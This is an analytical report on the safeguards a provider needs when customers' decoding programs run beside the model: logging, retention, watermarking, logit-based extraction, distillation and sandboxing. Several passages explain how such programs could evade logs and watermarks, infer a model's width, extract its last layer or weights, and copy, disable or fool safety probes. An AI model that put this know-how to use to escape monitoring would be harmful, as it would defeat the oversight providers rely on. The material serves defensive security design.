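Customers' programs are easy to store. The compiled programs in the Pie paper range from 96 kilobytes to 6.7 megabytes, and a provider could keep one copy of each and identify later runs by a short fingerprint of the file. But the largest program includes a JavaScript runtime, which runs other code. A program like that could receive its instructions in a message after launch, so the provider might learn very little from the stored code about what the program did.

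The provider can't directly record which token a program chooses, because the customer's code makes the choice. Pie's control layer receives the token only when the program submits it for the next forward pass. By recording which cached text each pass continues, the provider could reconstruct the run as a tree, in which abandoned drafts are branches that the program stopped extending. Tokens that the program never submits to the model would appear only in the program's outgoing messages, possibly after the program has changed them.

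The provider could instead record everything that enters the program and rerun the program if an investigation requires it. The record would have to include the program's random numbers and clock readings as well as its messages, and the model's probabilities in the rerun would have to match the original ones closely enough to produce the same choices. Saving the original probabilities would make the rerun more reliable. At eight bytes per entry, Pie's default list of 256 tokens takes about 2 kilobytes per step, or about 1 megabyte for 500 steps.

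### How much there would be to log

Gim and colleagues counted how many calls programs made for each token of final output. Plain text completion needed about 1.6 calls to the inference layer, which runs the model, and 1.5 to the control layer. Beam search needed about 17 and 13, because it works on several drafts at once and only the draft it selects counts as output. The paper gives the number of drafts as three in one place and five in another, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many calls a particular beam search needs.

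By these figures, a 500-token reply would take about 1,550 calls with plain completion and 15,000 with beam search. If each log entry took 50 bytes, the logs would take about 78 kilobytes for plain completion and 750 for beam search, compared with roughly 2 kilobytes for the reply as English text. A million beam-search replies a day would produce 750 gigabytes of logs, or 22.5 terabytes over 30 days. That is much more than a conventional log, but a company that serves large models could easily store it.

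Recording the calls a customer's program makes probably wouldn't slow the service much. If each log entry took 10 microseconds, recording the 30 calls behind each beam-search token would add 0.3 milliseconds, while Pie took about 66 milliseconds per token for plain completion with the largest model tested. A provider could also skip logging calls that only reserve or release memory.

Interpreting the records is harder, because a monitor trained on conversations would have to work with a tree of drafts, many of which the customer never received. The provider could start with simple measures, such as the number of drafts and how often a classifier stopped one. The share of discarded text would be a poor warning sign by itself, because beam search discards most of its drafts in normal use. Repeated stops followed by small changes to the same request would be more informative.

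### Retention rules and the privacy objection

Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for models it considers substantially more capable and more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November 2026. Unless Anthropic expressly authorises it, customers can't use these models with zero data retention (ZDR), under which a provider doesn't store prompts or replies after answering. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

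Cloud companies that resell the models also apply the rule. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, blocks a request if the customer has chosen zero retention but the model requires storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

OpenAI still offers ZDR on its newest models. Approved organisations can use ZDR with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on eligible parts of the service, under the terms in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*.

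Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. It may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

Many businesses object to retention because the data belongs to people who trusted them with it. Companies told Anthropic that if another firm stored their data, they would have to notify their customers and update contracts. Some must also follow strict rules on who may see legally privileged material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the concern that the 30-day retention period puts safety monitoring next to potential government access, because it coincided with a White House order on voluntary sharing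 of new models with the government.

Anthropic initially responded by restricting access to the stored conversations. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. These limits don't help a company whose rules forbid any outside storage.

For those companies, Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta in November 2026. The customer keeps the data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. When they detect a problem, they create a report without prompts or replies for the customer's security team, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic is also temporarily letting eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for internal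 business applications. The 30-day rule remains the default, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called the change a reversal.

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, also looks for patterns across interactions without giving staff access to the text. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a problem, which it can use to decide whether to act. The customer can investigate using its own records and choose whether to share them in an appeal.

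Alerting the customer works well when an employee misuses the model, an agent exceeds its instructions or someone steals the company's access key. It would do little against a customer who set out to cause harm. In that case, the provider needs its own signal, even if the signal contains no text.

Customers would have more reason to object to logging with a decoding program, because a full log would include their code, the pages it fetched and rejected drafts. Anthropic's rules for related features suggest how a provider might handle this. Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic doesn't store prompts or replies for structured outputs, but it caches the customer's schema for up to 24 hours after its last use. It tells healthcare customers not to put patient information in schemas, and a provider could give the same warning about program code. Anthropic's code execution tool isn't covered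 by ZDR, and the company can keep data from its containers for up to 30 days.

A design like EFS could work for decoding programs if the provider's software wrote the log, because a program that wrote its own log could leave things out. The provider would also need a way to detect later changes to a log kept in storage that the customer controls. The customer would pay some of the cost, since cloud companies already charge EFS customers for storing, reading and writing the data. A program that makes 15,000 calls for one reply could therefore be expensive to monitor unless the server grouped the log entries.

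### Acting against one end customer

Many businesses resell access to a model or build it into a product. If one of their users breaks the rules, banning the business's account also punishes the business and its other users. On 20 October 2026, Anthropic launched user profiles, which let a business identify the end customer behind each request so that Anthropic can restrict or ban that customer alone. The business can look up which of its profiles are restricted. A profile can represent an individual user or a company that buys access through the business.

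Profiles contain information about end customers but no prompts or replies. Anthropic stores the profiles until the business deletes them, even if the business otherwise has zero data retention. The business supplies the information, so a careless or dishonest business could put several people under one profile or create many profiles for one person.

A long-running decoding program could serve hundreds of end customers after a single launch. A profile attached to the launch wouldn't identify which customer was responsible for a particular forward pass, and the program could combine text from several people. Requiring a separate run for each end customer would be a simple solution, especially since Pie can start a program in under a tenth of a second. Each run would then have its own profile, and the provider could stop one run without interrupting the others.

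Enforcement also depends on who wrote the code. If an end customer misuses a sound program, it makes sense to restrict that person. But if a business designed its program to evade safeguards, the provider has to block the program wherever it runs.

Program fingerprints could help with this and might also reveal links between accounts that look unrelated. But Gim and colleagues expect many applications to run programs that someone else has compiled, so thousands of honest customers could share a fingerprint. A rare program that appears in several new accounts would be better evidence of a link. But a small change to the code would produce a new fingerprint, so the provider would also have to compare what the programs did. The same records could help it detect distillation, where someone collects a model's outputs to train another model.

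### How a sampler adds a watermark

Logs can connect text with an account only while the provider keeps them. A watermark is part of the text itself and can show that a particular company's model probably helped write it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes using a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, based on the preceding text, and making the green tokens slightly more likely.

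The strictest version of the method samples only green tokens, as *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains. This makes detection easy but can force the model to avoid the only correct word. The softer version adds a fixed amount, $\delta$, to the logit of every green token:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i + \delta g_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + \delta g_j)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's logit for token $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. This is the same calculation as a logit bias, except that the provider chooses the tokens and changes them at every step.

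In the earlier soup example, "pan", "pot" and "microwave" had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If only "pot" is green and $\delta$ is 2, the probabilities become 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035. The model now usually writes "pot", which is still a sensible word. But if a red token had a probability of 0.999 and all the others were green, its probability would only fall to about 0.993. The watermark therefore has little effect where one token is almost certain to come next.

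To test a text, someone who knows the rule reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If $G$ of the $T$ tokens are green and each green list contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the score is

$$Z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would predict, and the denominator is the typical size of random variation. With half the vocabulary green, an unwatermarked 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens. A count of 130 gives a score of 4.2, which would occur in fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked texts of that length.

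Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. A larger $\delta$ and a smaller green list strengthened the watermark but could distort the text. The choice of decoder also affected the watermark's strength. With beam search over eight drafts and $\delta$ set to 2, the average detection score exceeded 5 after as few as 35 tokens. Beam search looks for text with a high total probability, and $\delta$ makes green tokens more probable, so the search tends to find text with many of them.

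Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text adds its watermark when tokens are randomly sampled. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature* in 2024, describes three parts: a generator that produces a random seed at each step, a sampling algorithm that uses the seed to choose a token, and a scoring function that later checks whether the tokens fit the seeds. The sampling algorithm draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs them through a knockout tournament, where scores derived from the seed decide the winners.

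In a simpler version of the same idea, a number calculated from a secret key and the last few words determines where the dart from the first section lands. If the number is 0.7, the dart lands on "pot". The choice looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text matches the results more often than chance would explain.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Google DeepMind used SynthID-Text on part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Detection is less reliable for short passages, factual statements and code, where the model has fewer equally good choices. Heavy rewriting can remove the watermark.

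Claude's watermark doesn't identify the user or organisation. If harmful text appears online, a detector might show that Claude was probably involved, but Anthropic would still need its logs to find the account. A program that rewrites the model's text could weaken the watermark and make the text harder to match with the logs.

### When the customer does the sampling

With SynthID-Text, the provider adds the watermark when it randomly draws each token. If a customer's program receives the model's ordinary probabilities and makes its own random draws, the output has no such watermark, even if the program follows the probabilities exactly.

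The green-list method would do better in that case. The provider could add $\delta$ to the green tokens' logits before giving the program the probabilities, and normal sampling would then produce watermarked text. But the program could choose tokens by some other rule or insert its own text. If the customer's code wrote half of the 200 tokens in the earlier example, the expected number of green tokens would fall from 130 to 115 and the score from 4.2 to 2.1. About one in 60 unwatermarked texts would score that high by chance, which is too many for a reliable test.

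Keyed draws could also interfere with legitimate searches. In the dart version, the same words and key always produce the same number, so a program that generated 100 drafts from one prompt would get 100 identical drafts. The provider would have to vary the key or leave some choices random, which would complicate detection or weaken the watermark.

Even simple numeric settings can affect a watermark. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries its watermark but might not if a customer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for Claude Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't explain the cause, but the provider's own decoder still chooses the tokens in each case. Claude Haiku 5.5, which isn't on the list, can return an error when a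 customer sends those settings. A decoding program gives customers far more control than these settings, which already make the watermark unreliable.

### Marking duties under Article 50

Since 2 August 2026, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have required AI providers that serve the EU market to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Systems launched before that date have a transition period. Anthropic and about 190 others have signed a code of practice on how to comply. Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

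Article 50 also requires some publishers to disclose AI-generated text to readers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text*, a law firm's analysis, explains that this duty generally covers published text that informs the public about certain matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if someone legally responsible for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text and documented the review. Even when a publisher is exempt, the AI provider must still mark what its system generates.

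Decoding programs make it less clear who has that duty. The provider's model computes the probabilities, but the customer's code produces the text, so the customer might count as the provider of the finished system. Anthropic already advises businesses that build products with Claude to assess their own obligations under Article 50. A customer's program could add its own watermark, but Anthropic's detector wouldn't recognise it without the customer's key.

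A provider could keep its watermark in the output of many programs by offering a sampling function alongside the raw probabilities. When a program called the function, the server would draw a token using the provider's watermark key. An agent that mainly needs control over its cache and tools could use this function and lose little. For programs with their own sampling rules, the provider could run its watermark detector on long outgoing messages, but a low score would be weak evidence if the message was mostly code or the customer's own words.

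## What token probabilities reveal about a model

A customer's program needs the model's probabilities to do its own sampling, but those probabilities also carry information about the model. Researchers have used them to work out the size of commercial models and copy part of their parameters. A competitor could use them to train its own model.

### The pattern in a model's outputs

The last step of a forward pass turns a hidden vector, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

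$$z = Wx$$

Here $x$ is the hidden vector and $W$ is a matrix with one row per token. The model's width, $h$, is the number of entries in $x$ and the number of columns in $W$. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, $W$ holds about 410 million parameters.

In the soup example, suppose the hidden vector has only two numbers, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0) for "pan", (0, 1) for "pot" and (1, −2) for "microwave". The hidden vector (2, 1) then gives the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0. A different prompt would give different logits, but the logit for "microwave" would always equal the logit for "pan" minus twice the logit for "pot". If we plot each set of three logits as a point in space, all the points lie on one plane.

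The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real model. With a width $h$ of 4,096, only 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 logits, so every output lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space. Outputs from different prompts add new directions until they span that subspace. After that, each new output is a linear combination of earlier ones, so someone with enough outputs can infer $h$. Logprobs (the logarithms of token probabilities) have the same structure, because each is the token's logit minus a constant shared by the whole vocabulary.

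The subspace also reveals much of the last layer, $W$, though not its exact values. For any invertible matrix $G$ with $h$ rows and columns,

$$Wx = (WG)(G^{-1}x)$$

Multiplying a model's last layer $W$ by an invertible matrix $G$, and its hidden vectors by $G^{-1}$, leaves the logits exactly the same, so nobody can tell from the outputs whether the provider's last layer is $W$ or $WG$.

### The extraction experiments of 2024

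Two research teams showed in 2024 that this was a practical problem for commercial services. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
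| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Correct but unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Correct but unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage, where their copy was nearly identical to the original once they allowed for the unknown matrix $G$. They did not recover the last layers of the other three models, to protect the weights, and later deleted the data from the attack.

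OpenAI's service returned logprobs for only the few most likely tokens, not a complete set of logits, and it let customers set a logit bias. A bias can bring an unlikely token into the reported list, so customers could combine the two features to learn probabilities that the service would otherwise have left out. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack was possible with logit bias alone, but about ten times cheaper with both features.

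Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and put the cost of this work at under $1,000. Their measurements gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the true width at 4,096, which was partly a guess, based on the fact that developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only increase the measured width. They also suggested that the model used around 7 billion parameters per token, since most known models of that width are about that size, though the total could be much higher if only part of the network runs for each token.

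Carlini's team describes the disclosure in a web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted how customers could combine logit bias with logprobs, which makes the attack more expensive but still possible. Anthropic wasn't vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias. OpenAI has since removed logprobs from GPT-6.2.

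Carlini and colleagues extracted only the model's last layer. Earlier layers contain nonlinear operations, which break the simple relationship between hidden vectors and outputs, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer accounts for about 0.4% of the parameters. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer, but they were concerned that precise parameters could be extracted from a deployed model at all, and that later attacks might extract more.

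Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the harm. The subspace changes when a provider retrains the whole model, so it works as a signature. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, and auditors could catch a company selling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. The researchers argued that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that providers therefore had no need to change their services.

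That argument is reasonable for width but weaker for the complete probabilities, which Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge are useful for copying a model's behaviour. They answered that this threat already existed and that their method only made it more efficient. That added efficiency is an important consideration for a provider deciding whether to give customers' programs the complete probabilities.

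### What later research found

More recent work has extracted other details from much less data. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, used a single response to identify the number format of a model's logits. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit numbers, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The format reveals little about how a model works, but it is an engineering detail that customers wouldn't expect to find in 20 log probabilities.

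Logits can also reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether a small classifier could use logits to recover details of an input that the question wasn't about. The logits of the most likely tokens contained much of this information. The classifier did better than chance even with the top 20 logits and as few as 100 training examples. Customers already know what they sent, so the leak matters if the context also contains the provider's instructions or a third party's data.

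Researchers have also recovered hidden prompts and the decoding algorithm a service uses, according to the survey of earlier work in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024). The paper itself is about the theory of copying simpler models in full, including hidden Markov models, an early way of modelling language. Extending such results to a modern commercial model would be much harder.

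### What a program on the server can collect

The 2024 attacks were expensive mainly because customers had to reconstruct each set of probabilities from many small responses, which a decoding program wouldn't have to do. The full distributions for a 1,000-token reply take up about 200 megabytes, which is impractical to send to a customer, but Gim and Zhong's Symphony passes them directly to code running alongside the model. Forbidding customers to combine logit bias with logprobs would achieve nothing in this case, because the program already has every probability and can apply any bias itself.

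The program wouldn't need to run for long either. Inferring a model width of 4,096 takes slightly more than 4,096 different outputs, and about nine ordinary 500-token replies involve that many forward passes. A provider therefore couldn't prevent this by watching for heavy use.

A limit on outgoing data would protect the model's last layer better than its width. The program could work out the width from the probabilities on the server and report it as a single number. A copy of the last layer would be much larger. At two bytes per parameter, the 410 million parameters in the example take up about 820 megabytes. A limit could make copying the layer off the server slow and easy to notice, but it would also hinder programs that process large files.

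The probabilities reveal only the last layer, so a program would have to escape its sandbox to expose the rest of the weights. But a provider that considers its models' size and design confidential should assume that any customer with full probability distributions can work out a model's width.

### Limiting what programs receive

By default, Pie gives programs a shorter list of token probabilities than Symphony does. It limits the list to 256 tokens to save memory, because Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but customers can change the limit. A provider that wanted to use this limit as a safeguard would have to set a maximum that customers couldn't raise.

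For ordinary sampling, 256 tokens are plenty. They may not be enough for a program that enforces a grammar, because the grammar may require a token that isn't on the list, such as a closing bracket in the middle of a sentence. Gim and colleagues also say that watermarking needs broad access to the distribution. The provider could add a function that returns the probability of any token the program specifies, but this would restore the access customers had in 2024, when they could use a logit bias to bring chosen tokens into the reported list.

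A cap also does little to protect details of the input. *What do your logits know?* examined models with 33 to 41 layers and found a lot of information in the top two logits per layer, or 66 to 82 logits in all. Pie's default list is at least three times as long.

Adding noise would make the probabilities themselves less accurate. If the server added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logits in the soup example, the ratio between the probabilities of "pan" and "pot" would typically change by about 15%. That would hardly affect a casual conversation, but errors build up in a program that compares long drafts by their total probability. Customers could also easily defeat noise that changed on every pass, because averaging 100 passes over the same text would reduce it by a factor of ten. Carlini and colleagues therefore studied noise that stays the same whenever the prompt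 is the same. They found that more noise made their copy of the layer less accurate but also made the outputs less useful.

Rounding has the advantage that repeating a pass gives the same rounded numbers. Rounding logprobs to a few digits would probably hide the number format that Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred, with little effect on most customers. Hiding the width would take much coarser rounding. Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of LLaMA 7B just as easily when they stored its weights with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. That test rounded the weights and not the outputs, but it suggests that mild imprecision isn't enough. Severe rounding would particularly affect rare tokens. If the server rounded probabilities to two decimal places, every token below 0.5% would appear to have zero probability, and a program searching for an unusual but correct word could miss it.

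Quotas must allow normal work, so they can't protect something that eight or nine replies reveal, but they could still limit large-scale copying. A quota would need to count distributions instead of calls, because Symphony returns a distribution for every token in the submitted text, and a single call can contain thousands of tokens. Carlini and colleagues point out that rate limits also require the provider to keep records of every customer's requests, and that stopping someone from spreading the work over many accounts requires analysing those records together, which creates a privacy risk.

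A provider can also disguise the model's width, though this hides nothing else about the model. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide instead of 768 by adding columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise. The additions can be small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

The strictest option is to keep the probabilities on the server. A program could submit a list of forbidden tokens, and the server would apply the list, draw a token and return only that. Carlini and colleagues say that replacing logit bias with such a block list would have prevented their attack. This design would suit customers who need a particular format, and it is close to what Microsoft's AICI offers. But customers who want to rank drafts, measure the model's confidence or invent their own sampling rule would lose their main reason to send a program. A provider could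 reasonably share the probabilities with only those customers, under a contract and with closer monitoring.

### Why probabilities help train a copy

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it on a developer's model without permission.

If the teacher picks "pan" in the soup example, a student that receives only the text learns that "pan" was the chosen word. With the probabilities, it also learns that "pot" was a plausible alternative and "microwave" a less likely one. The usual training loss for a student that has the probabilities is

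$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's. Training on text replaces the sum with $-\ln q_s$, where $s$ is the token the teacher happened to choose. Over many samples, both versions have the same average and lead the student towards the same result, but a single sample is a very noisy substitute for the full list. To estimate the 9% probability of "microwave" with a standard error of one percentage point, someone would need about 800 draws from the same context. One forward pass gives it exactly.

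That comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage. Student models learn from similar sentences as well as identical ones, and text from a capable teacher is already valuable. A student that splits text into different tokens than the teacher does can't use the teacher's probabilities directly. Still, a program with access to probabilities could get more training value from each exchange. It could also use the teacher to score text the student wrote, which a service that returns only replies wouldn't allow.

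### The reported campaigns

Recent accusations suggest that companies already gain a lot from models' text and written reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

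*數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 台灣產經新聞網, describes a larger campaign. It says Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many honest customers would exceed. A limit on each account would have done little to stop this, so the provider had to find the connection between accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

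That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said the three developers named in Anthropic's February post, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. Separately, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. One campaign involved 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude's reasoning, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report.

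These accounts come from the companies that say they were copied and from their government, and the public evidence for some details is thin. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's AI sector. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic's identifier for that model is dated 29 September 2025, after that period ended. Large-scale copying is still plausible, since Anthropic has given specific figures for several campaigns, but it is much less clear how much the copying contributed to the resulting models.

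Anthropic's safety argument is that the student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards. Output classifiers and account monitoring are part of the provider's service, so they don't transfer with the text. A student might learn some refusals from examples, but whoever trains it can leave those examples out.

The size of the exported data would affect how easily a competitor could use a decoding program for distillation. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges had a 500-token reply, the text would take up about 60 GB. Full distributions for the same replies would take up about 2.9 million GB, which would be very hard to export unnoticed. Pie's top-256 lists would take up only about 29,000 GB and would normally contain nearly all the probability. A cap chosen to save memory could therefore make distillation easier by shrinking the data to a size that a determined competitor could download.

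The US agencies recommend better detection, information sharing between companies and subtle changes to the answers that suspected distillers receive. If a customer runs a decoding program, the provider could alter the probabilities the program reads instead of the words. But a false alarm would then give an honest customer worse results without explanation. A similar approach drew strong objections in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made the model less effective for developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). It soon made them visible, as the model's safeguards against distillation had been from the start, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff".

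### Preserved thinking and its cost to developers

A model's written reasoning is especially useful for training a student model because it includes the steps that led to the answer. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning before returning it to developers as "thinking blocks". In a long conversation, the developer's software sends the blocks back with each new message so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning.

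Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction introduced in 2026. When a developer sends back a block of Claude's encrypted reasoning, the server now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed, in which case Claude answers without that reasoning. Anthropic explains that distillers, who train other models on Claude's outputs, commonly edit earlier parts of a conversation, which could get Claude to reveal the reasoning that encryption was meant to hide.

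The rule first applied to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. It covers those accounts on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released in November. Several models also accept thinking blocks only from the account that created them or a linked account. This makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban, and it protects private information in shared or leaked transcripts.

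Honest developers also edit conversations. They summarise old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. LiteLLM, a tool for working with models from several companies, warns that rebuilding the system prompt or tools during a conversation now causes an error on newer accounts. Anthropic offers methods for summarising conversations and changing tools, both still in beta, and says that unchanged histories also make cached prompts easier to reuse. Dropping the blocks avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude generates, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix.

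Removing sensitive information is particularly awkward. In a technical guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic tells developers who delete a secret or personal data from a conversation to also delete every thinking block after that information first appeared. A company that deletes a customer's address from near the start of a long task may have to discard almost all of Claude's reasoning.

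This protection would be hard to combine with decoding programs. A program that chooses the reasoning tokens has to receive them unencrypted. Even if the provider ran the reasoning stage itself, the KV cache would contain the reasoning in processed form. A program that could edit the surrounding context, or analyse the probabilities that follow, might recover some of it. To apply the same rule, the provider would have to let programs add to the cache but not remove or hide anything that came before the reasoning. That would rule out one of Pie's most useful optimisations, in which an agent drops descriptions of tools it no longer needs.

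## Isolating customers' code from the model and its host

Limits on probabilities, caches and outgoing messages work only if the customer's program has to go through the provider's functions. A program that can run any code on the server can read data directly from memory. The provider therefore needs a sandbox, and a series of flaws in widely used serving software in 2026 showed the risks of lacking a good one.

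### What an escape would expose

The weights are usually the most valuable thing on the server. An attacker can recover at most a model's last layer from probabilities, but an escaped program could copy every layer. In July 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported a more direct route in SGLang. If the operator had set no access keys, an outsider could use two of the server's functions to start a transfer of all the model's weights.

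Large models are somewhat harder to steal because they take longer to copy. At two bytes per parameter, a 501-billion-parameter model like Reflection AI's takes up about 1 terabyte. Copying it off the server would take a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, but nine days if the provider limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. Copying an 8-billion-parameter model would take under four hours even at the slower rate.

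Other tenants' text is easier to steal than model weights because there is much less of it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in at a company that sells private access to open models. The intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed customers' requests as that server processed them, including those sent in a confidential mode.

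That mode relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a program's memory from the host machine and its operator. This protection made no difference here because the intruder's code was running inside the protected environment with SGLang.

The intruder also moved from the inference server to other systems. NEAR AI confirmed the theft of account details for about 100 users and of data from 18 customers' agents, including chat histories. The logs exposed two customers' access keys. An inference server often needs credentials for storage, billing and logging, so a provider should give it as few as possible and limit each one to its purpose.

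An escaped program could also attack the safeguards. If a probe runs on the same server, an intruder could copy its parameters and threshold, then test disguised text against the copy elsewhere until something passed. The copy would still be useful after the provider fixed the vulnerability, so the provider would probably have to train a new probe. An intruder might also switch the probe off or change log entries before the server sends them to storage. Moving text classifiers and log storage to separate machines reduces this risk. Moving a probe is harder because the server would have to send the model's activations along with the text.

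### The SGLang vulnerability

SGLang's option for accepting logits processors in requests also let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without an account or password, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (18 May 2026). SGLang loaded the Python object in the request without validating it.

MITRE's catalogue entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-7304, includes a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which judged that attackers could automate the attack and that success would give them total control of the software. CISA listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

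The danger comes from the format used to send the processor. A JSON message contains only data, such as numbers, strings and lists, but a file in Python's pickle format also contains instructions for rebuilding an object. The receiving computer executes those instructions as it loads the file, as CERT/CC explained in an earlier notice, so whoever writes the file can choose what the computer runs. SGLang used dill, a library that extends pickle to carry functions as well.

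Loading such an object therefore means running the sender's code before the server has a processor to inspect. A sandbox that covered only the processor's later work on the logits would start too late.

CERT/CC recommends replacing pickle with JSON, XML or msgpack (a compact data format). Any of them would suit a request that lists forbidden tokens. A custom function is harder to handle because the server can safely receive its source code as a JSON string but still has to run it. Requiring a password would have kept strangers out, but every paying customer would still have had full access to the machine. A provider that accepts customers' functions needs a data-only format to receive them and a sandbox to run them.

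vLLM avoids this particular hole because its requests can only activate a processor that the operator loaded at start-up.

Some SGLang operators may have turned on the option without meaning to accept outsiders' code. *Three RCEs in SGLang*, by Antiproof, the security firm that found the flaw, notes that the option is off by default but that SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving the models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. An operator who followed that advice to get better results from DeepSeek-R1 would also have made the server accept code in requests.

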